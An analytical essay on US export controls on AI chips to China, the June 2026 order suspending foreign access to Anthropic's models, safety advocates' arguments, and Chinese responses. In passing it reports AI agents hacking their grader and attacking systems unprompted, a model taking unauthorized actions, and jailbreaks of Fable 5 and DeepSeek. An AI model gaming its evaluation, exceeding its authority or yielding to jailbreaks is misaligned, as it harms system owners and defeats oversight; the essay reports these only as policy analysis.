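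The conditions give a better idea of what BIS wanted to protect. For example, under the 50 percent cap on a seller's shipments, if Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship at most 300,000 to China and Macau, and BIS could approve fewer. Under the diffusion rule, Switzerland's ordinary license holders would have shared about 50,000 chips over three years.

Sellers must also certify that exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to ensure China's advanced computing capabilities would not exceed "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This standard is relative, so China's computing power could grow very quickly and still meet it, provided that America's stayed ahead.

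A relative test fits poorly with the earlier military argument. In January 2025, BIS repeated its finding that foreign armed forces and intelligence services could use "even small quantities" of advanced chips to improve their capabilities. A nuclear weapons laboratory can run better simulations with less computing power than the whole United States has. In the 2026 preamble, BIS neither withdrew that finding nor explained why larger quantities had become acceptable.

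It relied on safeguards instead. Sales to prohibited military users remain illegal, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. The seller must list remote users located in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. These steps would help if buyers reported honestly, but BIS restricted all of China in 2022 mainly because it doubted sellers could know where their goods would end up. The independent laboratory test does not address this doubt, because it checks the chip's performance, not its future use.

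The preamble does not mention weapons, surveillance, human rights or cyberattacks. The word "safety" appears once, in a description of the standards testing laboratories apply to products. An agency has less reason to list dangers when it loosens a control than when it tightens one, so the omission does not prove that officials had stopped believing in them. Still, BIS had once cited those dangers to justify the control, and it could have argued that they had shrunk or that the new safeguards addressed them.

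### The order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the company had released both models three days earlier.

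Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. To ensure compliance, the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. An online service with users around the world cannot easily establish which of them are US citizens. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

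The government's letter did not specify the security concern. Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) also reported this, based on the company's account. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Chow likewise writes that officials had reportedly found ways to bypass safeguards. If this was the reason, the order addressed the risk of people misusing the model, most likely for cyberattacks, and not the risk of a model acting on its own.

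Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass, and that defenders used this ability every day. Finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it, so the same request can help an attacker. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the problem look small, and the government published no account of its own.

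The disagreement is partly about how strong safeguards have to be. Anthropic distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks some information in specific circumstances, from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually, and it kept customer data for 30 days to detect and study attacks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. That follows if officials objected simply because a bypass existed. They may instead have thought this bypass led to something worse than the examples Anthropic saw, but they did not say so publicly.

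The order's legal basis is also unclear. Anthropic reported that the government cited "national security authorities", but it did not name a statute or regulation. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain how an order could cover a British engineer in San Francisco. Nationality is a natural distinction in export law, but it is a poor way to separate dangerous users from harmless ones, because the rules do not cover an American hacker in the same city who could use the same jailbreak.

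The diffusion rule probably did not supply the authority for the June order, although it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule's model control covered stored weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface. BIS also exempted regular foreign employees of American developers and treated 18 allies and partners more favorably. The June order, as Anthropic described it, had none of these exceptions. In January 2025, BIS was worried that someone might steal a model and strip out its safeguards. If Anthropic was right about what triggered the order, officials in June 2026 no longer trusted the safeguards on the developer's own service.

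In *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Stanciuc (2026) called the order a reversal. Thirteen months earlier, the Commerce Department had promised an inclusive strategy for American AI, and in January it had opened the way for more chip sales to China. Its order cut off users in allied countries as well as China. Anthropic complied but called the action disproportionate. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law, with decisions based on technical facts.

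The order lasted less than three weeks. Zafar (2026) reported on July 1, in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, that the department had lifted the controls without ever explaining them and that Anthropic had restored access. Zafar added that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger military systems. The timing is consistent with a motive other than the jailbreak but does not establish one.

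## The safety advocates' case for restricting chips

Anthropic, whose strongest models the Commerce Department briefly restricted in June 2026, supports export controls on chips for China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended them in essays and interviews since January 2025. Other safety advocates support them for different reasons, and some would prefer a treaty.

Advocates make five separate arguments that denying chips to China lowers the risk of catastrophe. They say it would keep decisive power from an authoritarian state, gain time for safety work, reduce the number of developers who must coordinate, delay less careful developers, and make it possible to verify an agreement. Amodei has relied most on the argument about state power, which has little to do with whether anyone can control AI.

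### Keeping decisive power from China's government

Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to some American ones at lower cost. He wanted to show that this did not weaken the case for the controls. When training gets cheaper, he argued, companies spend the savings on training smarter models, so they still want as many chips. The rest of his case has five steps:

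1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
2. China cannot soon make chips that compete with American ones, and smugglers cannot hide millions of them. Well-enforced export controls can therefore decide whether China gets enough.
3. If China gets them, the world will be "bipolar". China could put more talent and money into military AI than the United States does, and might take a commanding lead in everything.
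4. If China does not get them, the world will be "unipolar", at least for a time. The United States and its allies might make their lead last, because AI systems can help to build smarter ones.
5. China's government has violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad, and it would act with less restraint if it matched the United States in AI. Washington should therefore keep the controls and close their loopholes.

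DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, but Amodei did not think this showed that the controls had failed. He thought they were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that traders could hide a billion dollars of business but not a hundred billion. Some of DeepSeek's chips were H20s, which were still legal to export to China, and he wanted the government to ban those exports too.

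None of the five steps concerns alignment, loss of control or misuse by small groups. Amodei assumed that powerful AI would serve its owners, and asked only who the owners would be. In a footnote he said the goal was to prevent authoritarian countries from "gaining military dominance", and that they should still enjoy the benefits of AI in science and medicine. This goal is close to the military reasons in BIS's rules, and achieving it would not protect anyone if an American company's alignment work failed.

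In January 2025 he described AI that builds better AI as a way to turn a temporary lead into a durable one. But in September 2026 he gave it as his first reason for slowing down, because it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. A country that tried to use it to secure its lead would therefore run the risk he later warned about.

Amodei repeated the argument about state power in January 2026, days after BIS eased its policy on the H200. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called the planned sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In a session there on artificial general intelligence, he also disputed the idea that selling chips would bind China to American supply chains, Analytics India Magazine reported.

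In June 2026 he discussed AI safety and chip controls in separate sections of a longer essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In the section on public safety, he proposed that independent testers examine powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, much as regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

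In discussing leadership by democracies, Amodei proposed a coalition of countries that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. He expected AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and wrote that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He hoped every country would eventually join, but if some did not, he thought the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression". This is explicitly a policy of containment, although he directed it at governments that refuse the coalition's standards.

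Safety and chip controls are partly linked. In his introduction, Amodei listed export controls among the measures that safety advocates had supported because they kept options open for later. But Anthropic's statements to governments still separate the two. Its response to the Paris AI summit of February 2025 discussed the supply of chips under its first point, that democracies must lead, and misuse and the risks of autonomous AI under a second point, about international talks. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

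Of the five arguments, this one most directly supports a control aimed at a country, but it also depends on trusting the countries that keep the chips. Amodei said nothing in January 2025 about how an American government might abuse a lasting lead. He addressed this in the June 2026 essay, where he called for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and for courts or other overseers to have authority over such weapons elsewhere.

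### Gaining time for safety work

Amodei made the case for more time in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September 2026. Anthropic had connected time with chips four months earlier, in a paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026). Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers could make AI much safer if they had longer to study current models before building stronger ones.
2. A company with a rival close behind releases models sooner and tests them less, and its government hesitates to regulate for fear of falling behind.
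3. Chinese labs have too few chips, so tighter controls would widen the American lead.
4. With a wide lead, American companies and officials can slow down without letting China overtake them.
5. They do slow down, and use the time for safety work.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he believed that researchers could learn a great deal from models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

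A recent accident had helped to persuade Amodei. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei worried that a similar one could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centers, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

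This is the main safety argument for the controls because it rests on a real link between chips and alignment. Its claim about competitive pressure is plausible, but American labs also put that pressure on each other. If Anthropic and OpenAI are only a few months apart, each has reason to hurry even if every Chinese lab shuts down.

The claim that companies will slow down has even less support. In the outcome Anthropic hopes for in 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones "and the lead is growing". If American developers slowed down to be careful, the lead would shrink. Anthropic does mention breathing room, but for democracies to set rules and norms for AI. It does not say how many of those months developers should give up. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from a wider lead whether or not anyone used the time for safety.

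### Fewer developers to coordinate

A slowdown is easier to arrange among a few companies than among many. Amodei's plan of September 2026 moves from one company to all companies in democracies and then to the whole world, and in Anthropic's preferred future only a small number of American labs remain at the frontier. The reasoning behind both has four steps:

1. If one capable developer refuses to slow down, the others have less reason to do so.
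2. Frontier models require so many chips that labs without them fall out of the leading group.
3. If Chinese labs fall out, the remaining leaders are companies under American law.
4. Washington can then impose common safety standards and a speed limit on all of them.

The United States does have this power over its own companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A simple order might require them to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none to improve their models. Companies would have more trouble slowing down without the government's help. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between them are legally difficult and need government support.

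But export controls only delay the labs they exclude. A Chinese lab that is a year behind will reach the same abilities a year later, and has no reason to stop where the Americans stopped. Coordination among American companies therefore gains at most as much time as their lead. Having fewer developers also gives each one more power, which adds to the danger of domination.

Lifland and colleagues also point out that a slowdown in the United States would slow China. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and some might steal models or methods. Weaker American models would leave them less to copy. Coordination within the United States would therefore bring part of its benefit even if China kept its chips.

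### Delaying less careful developers

Some advocates fear Chinese labs less as servants of their government than as careless companies. Anthropic gives the fullest version:

1. Chinese labs take fewer precautions than American ones.
2. They often publish their models' weights, which makes safeguards easier to remove.
3. With fewer chips, these labs reach each dangerous ability later.
4. In the meantime, people who defend computer networks or watch for biological attacks can prepare.

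Anthropic supports the first claim with figures on testing. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Amodei had already discussed DeepSeek giving out information about biological weapons in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology.

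These figures are good evidence about misuse, although a lab may run tests it does not publish. They are poor evidence about loss of control. The accident that frightened Amodei happened at OpenAI, and he wrote that similar but milder ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic also reports that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models private, which would reduce the danger from published weights.

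Anthropic offers an example of what a head start can do. In April 2026, it gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

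A head start of this kind gives defenders time to work even if no AI company slows down, so this argument is stronger than the one about time for alignment. The head start helps more with software, which a company can repair in days, than with biology. Amodei acknowledges that attackers with biological weapons have a strong advantage over defenders.

### Counting chips to verify an agreement

Advocates who want a treaty value chips because inspectors can count them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on making models more capable. Under a limit it would spend 19 percent on that, and use most of the rest to serve customers. Advocates can build a case for controlling chips on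 this:

1. Rival countries will limit AI only if each can check that the other is complying.
2. Algorithms are easy to hide, but large stocks of chips are hard to hide, and auditors can examine what the chips are doing.
3. Countries could therefore agree to limit the computing power they spend on more capable models.
4. Such an agreement works only if inspectors know where nearly all the chips are.
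5. Governments should therefore control the sale of chips and keep records of where they go.

The audits cover the first three steps. Larsen and Dean designed them for companies, and Lifland and colleagues consider audited limits on compute promising for international agreements too. But this reasoning supports licensing and record-keeping more than refusing exports, because an inspector could count chips in Shanghai as easily as in Texas if China agreed.

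Refusing to sell China chips may even make its chips harder to count. Buyers who cannot order chips legally have reason to smuggle them, and Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Refusals also encourage China to make its own chips, for which the United States has no sales records.

Anthropic believes that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, which would also give Washington leverage. That could be right if Beijing wants chips badly enough to trade for them. But an agreement that freezes both countries at their current level is worse for the one that is behind, so a larger American lead might also make China less willing to sign.

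### Turning a ratio of chips into years

Several of these arguments depend on how long a lead the controls can produce. The gap in computing power gives a rough idea of how long that lead might be. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

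The American site is therefore about 14 times as large. Suppose that capacity at both sites grows fourfold a year. After one year the Chinese site reaches 28 percent of Colossus 2's present capacity, and after two years 112 percent. The exact lag is

ln(1 ÷ 0.07) ÷ ln(4) = 2.66 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.9 years.

If capacity only doubled each year, the same ratio would give a lag of 3.8 years. The result also depends on what one compares. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. In a text for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith compares Huawei's 2026 output, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, with about 6.89 million on the American side.

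| Comparison | American advantage | Lag if capacity doubles each year | Lag if it grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls, all AI compute | 11 times | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 times | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |
| Nvidia and Huawei output, 2026 | 25 times | 4.6 years | 2.3 years |
| Nvidia and Huawei output, 2027 | 50 times | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Feith's figures for 2026 | 43 to 111 times | 5.4 to 6.8 years | 2.7 to 3.4 years |

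All of these lags are longer than the gap between American and Chinese models. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to smuggled chips, rented foreign data centers and distillation. Chinese labs can use all three, so neither the size of one Chinese site nor Huawei's output measures the computing power they have.

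Better methods shorten the lag further. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that improvements in methods and efficiency cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. If Chinese labs got every improvement as soon as American labs did, each side's effective computing power would grow sixteenfold a year, fourfold from chips and fourfold from methods. At the 7 percent ratio, the lag would then be just under one year. It would be longer if American labs kept their methods secret.

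The calculation only illustrates the scale involved, because it treats two buildings as if they were two countries, gives both the same growth rate and assumes that models improve in step with the chips behind them. At fourfold annual growth, the three-year gap in Amodei's comparison with swordsmen would require a 64-fold advantage in chips, and each additional year would require another fourfold increase in that advantage.

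### How much of the lead goes to safety

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay, which no incident had prompted, was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

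The six-week delay is a direct test of whether a company with a lead will give up some of it for safety. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

The delay has a much smaller effect on dangerous abilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the delay postpones these abilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but continued the rest of its research, so its staff and models could keep finding improvements to use in January.

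Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that such a wait would delay superintelligence only modestly, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The table compares these measures with a cap on the compute that companies use to make models more capable.

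| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
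| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on compute for more capable models, from January 2027 | About a year until AI begins to improve itself very rapidly | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. But the steps Anthropic has taken for itself fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Only the cap on compute comes close, and no company has adopted it.

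Besides any delay in abilities, six more weeks of security work could help by keeping thieves from copying the next model, even if it arrives almost on schedule. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. Another asked whether the company had merely finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

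It is also unclear whether the lead over China had anything to do with the delay. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers worries about China partly by saying the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, which is the simplest form of the argument from time. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks during the summer after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Its models' behavior gave it a reason to pause that time, regardless of what China was doing.

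Amodei also uses the rivalry as a reason not to slow down too much. He rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anyone who wants to slow down and still stay ahead has to decide how many months of the lead to give up, and Amodei has not named a figure.

### Advocates who want a treaty or a full stop

Lifland thinks chip controls could not give the United States a long enough lead. In his view, developers need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and the American lead is far shorter than that. He would have the United States pause its own AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would turn to slowing China down only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then,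 he would use the extra time to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing the race.

Lifland treats measures against China as a fallback, whereas Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while the United States seeks safety talks with China. Their main disagreement is technical, about how long alignment will take. A lead might provide enough time if alignment takes another year or two of work, but if it takes ten, the two countries need an agreement regardless of who has more chips. Larsen and Dean reach a similar conclusion about their cap. They think the year it might gain would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and they would use that year to put a more lasting policy in place.

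Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants AI development to stop completely. He compares it to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver in that position gains nothing from being ahead of another car. Häggström first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

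Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that US export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They would prefer that the United States regulate AI at home, as China and European countries do, and believe that this need not stifle competition.

Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator who fears that AI could end in catastrophe, supports the controls and three chip bills that Amodei has endorsed, but he objects to how Amodei argues for them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an essay by Amodei, he wrote that describing the rivalry with China in aggressively adversarial terms makes a good outcome less likely.

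## How Chinese officials and analysts read the controls

Chinese officials have objected to the chip controls in much the same words since October 2022. They say the United States stretches "national security" to cover economic rivalry, and they rarely mention AI safety. Some Chinese scholars add that American concern about safety has merged with national security policy. A few writers come close to saying that AI safety language is a pretext for a policy that really aims to contain China.

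The best way to argue the pretext claim would be to compare BIS's reasons, which mainly concern China's military, with those of safety advocates, who fear a catastrophe. Hardly any Chinese texts make that comparison. The writers who come closest discuss Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, more than the export rules.

### "National security" and economic rivalry

The day after BIS issued its first chip rule, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, accused the United States of abusing export controls "to maintain its sci-tech hegemony", The Independent reported. Reuters (2022) quoted her as saying that the United States would "only hurt and isolate itself". Six days later, in Xinhua's *China to work with int'l community to oppose protectionism, bullying practices* (2022), she opposed America's "overstretching of the national security concept", the phrase that became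 standard.

China's Commerce Ministry made the same charge against the October 2023 rules, accusing Washington of abusing the concept of national security and of "unilateral bullying", according to Global Times' *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls* (2023). The ministry repeated the charge in October 2025, when Washington restricted sales to more Chinese organizations (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*).

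The word "overstretching" implies that the United States has a legitimate security interest but has gone beyond it. The ministries did not say where the proper limit lay, even when they responded at length to the diffusion rule of January 2025. The Commerce Ministry complained that Washington had ignored objections from American companies and was interfering in trade between other countries (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*, 2025).

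The next day, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry went further in the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*. He called AI "humanity's common asset" and said the United States had split the world into tiers, with access for "close" countries and barriers for the rest. He said the US's "real purpose" was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own progress.

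The diffusion rule supports the ministries' case better than the earlier rules do. BIS capped chip sales to countries that posed no military threat to the United States, and the White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". But the tiers did not divide rich countries from poor ones, because Singapore, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were all in the capped group.

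Global Times also printed an objection from an American company, Nvidia, which complained that the rules were "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" but would do nothing for American security. Like Guo, Nvidia thought the stated aim hid another one. But it reversed the Chinese objection, treating hostility to China as the pretext and the extension of Washington's control over ordinary technology worldwide as the real aim.

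State media developed the official argument in March 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Ding Gang, a senior editor at People's Daily and a senior fellow at Renmin University's Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies, wrote Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025). He compared the controls with CoCom, the Western body that kept advanced technology from communist countries during the Cold War. He saw talk of a Chinese AI threat as a mix of Cold War thinking, ideology and American fear of losing the lead. He answered the military argument only in general terms, arguing that wars depend on a country's strategy and not on its tools, and that China's strategy is defensive.

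Three weeks later, an unsigned column, *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025), summed up Washington's logic as "China must not lead". Lü Xiang, a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that the United States was in a panic and that blockades would push Chinese companies to do more of their own research. Neither column addressed the cases that BIS had cited since 2022, such as the National University of Defense Technology's use of American processors in supercomputers.

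BIS gave this reading better support ten months later, in January 2026, when it eased restrictions on sales of the H200. It did not mention weapons or surveillance, and wrote that China's computing capabilities should not exceed those of the United States, a standard close to "China must not lead". But the same decision let China buy better chips, which a government trying to hold back China's whole AI industry would have had little reason to allow.

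In *美国对华科技竞争"战争化"策略* (2025), Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, and Wang Biye, a master's student there, argue that the United States conducts technological competition with China like a war. They say Washington fears losing its hegemony as power shifts toward China, so it applies the old military strategies of attrition, denial, punishment and risk to China's technology. They see national security as the logic of this competition, and its goals as monopolizing technology and setting the standards.

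*The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025) says Washington's plan is to promote American AI around the world while suppressing China's influence. It was written by a team at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which the paper's translator links to the Ministry of State Security. The first part of the plan matches what American officials say openly.

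The controls themselves may have made such readings more common. Huang Rihan, a professor at the Central University for Nationalities, and Yao Haolong, a master's student at Huaqiao University, wrote in an article that AI leadership had become a tool of American hegemony. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who discusses the article, notes in her and Creemers' *Chinese Assessments of AI* that pessimistic views of this kind spread in China after Washington began to restrict chips.

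Chinese critics also stress the cost of the controls to American business. China Daily (2022) reported that experts saw a "systematic push to contain China's rise in technology" at the expense of chip companies, including American ones. In 2023, Global Times cited Boston Consulting Group's estimate that a complete ban on chip sales to China could cost American companies 37 percent of their revenue and up to 40,000 skilled jobs. The United States never imposed a complete ban, but even partial controls are hard to explain as economic self-interest, because a government that only wanted to enrich its chip companies would be unlikely to close off part of their largest market. An aim of containing China explains the cost better, but a military aim explains it just as well as containment does.

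### Xiao Qian on the merger of safety and security

Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and vice-dean of its Institute for AI International Governance. Unlike the ministries, she treats American AI safety as a subject in its own right. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, published by the South China Morning Post in April 2026 and reposted by her center in May, Xiao (2026) argues that Washington has moved over several years from AI safety toward strategic competition and technological control. She writes that safety rhetoric remains but is "increasingly fused with national security considerations".

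Xiao's main example is distillation, which she says changed from a question of technique and intellectual property into one of national security. Engineers use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models from larger ones. Its legal status is unclear, and American companies have used similar methods on one another. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet coordinated against Chinese distillation, and some American companies and policymakers warned that distilled models could be used for cyberattacks, disinformation or military purposes.

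Xiao connects this to the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. When a lead shrinks, improving one's own models is not enough to stay ahead, and she writes that "slowing competitors is becoming an equally important objective". Advisory bodies, export controls and technical standards draw companies into the government's strategy, and the companies then help decide which countries get the strongest AI. Developing countries must either join an ecosystem that a few firms control or pay to build their own.

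Xiao's account fits American AI policy as a whole better than it fits the chip rules. BIS justified the chip controls by citing China's military a year before President Biden's order on AI, so there was no earlier safety policy for security concerns to take over. The merger of safety and security is easier to see in the diffusion rule, where officials justified a single licensing system by citing both weapons built by non-experts and the spread of American technology.

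She defines "safety" as including ethical risks and harm from algorithms and does not discuss loss of control, so her meaning also differs somewhat from that of the advocates who fear catastrophe. She does not accuse anyone of inventing a danger. The merger she describes could happen if officials used sincere people's warnings for other purposes. She worries that "security narratives" will become "tools of exclusion", whatever the intent behind them.

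*从技术到权力* ("From technology to power", 2026), another Fudan article, by Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo, supports her view of the direction of policy. It cites research which found that American AI strategy grew more confrontational in Trump's second term while ideas about governance faded.

Other Chinese commentators argue that companies helped bring this about and then suffered for it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models and labeled the company a supply-chain risk when it refused. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) surveys the Chinese response. Several commentators wrote that firms such as Anthropic had presented their technology as vital to national security to gain contracts, market position and favorable rules, and that the government then used the same reasoning to claim control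 of the technology. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that "so-called 'national security'" had become a political tool for making companies serve the state.

Amodei gave these commentators material at Davos in January 2026. Bloomberg reported that he compared chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and warned of "incredible national security implications". The June 2026 order that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models gave them a stronger example. But the Atlantic Council points out that China's political system benefits from making American AI governance look chaotic. The Pentagon dispute is also poor evidence that Anthropic's safety language was empty, since the company accepted a serious loss of business to keep two of its restrictions.

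### Chinese replies to Amodei's 2025 essay

Amodei published his essay on DeepSeek and export controls in January 2025. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* describes the reactions of Chinese engineers, product managers and investors in WeChat groups that its author, a policy analyst, belongs to. Many thought Amodei was not entirely wrong but had left out important facts. One engineer complained that American AI executives were now engaged in politics and "picking sides". Another said that blowing out someone else's candle would not make Amodei's shine brighter.

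In a widely circulated rebuttal, one engineer argued that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have matched DeepSeek in 2024 or 2025, because the whole field was moving toward lower costs and better training for reasoning. He expected export controls to delay some breakthroughs in China, but thought investors, supply chains and Chinese hardware would provide ways around them over time. He therefore rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons and said AI was more like energy or cloud computing. He argued that the controls would fail, but did not ask whether Amodei's concern for safety was genuine.

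A longer commentary asks why Anthropic's CEO is hostile to DeepSeek and Chinese AI. It has two English versions, Coinlive's *Why Anthropic CEO is hostile to DeepSeek and Chinese AI* and the shorter *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* on GenAI Assembling. Neither names an author or identifies a Chinese original, so it is unknown where the commentary was first published. It is evidence that the argument circulated, but not of what any Chinese institution thinks.

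The commentator contrasts two of Amodei's essays. In the earlier one, Amodei hoped powerful AI would help end disease and poverty. A few months later, he wanted to deny China chips and keep the world "unipolar". The commentator calls this hypocritical and suggests a commercial motive. DeepSeek had shown that a cheap model could reason well, while Anthropic charged high prices and had not yet released a reasoning model.

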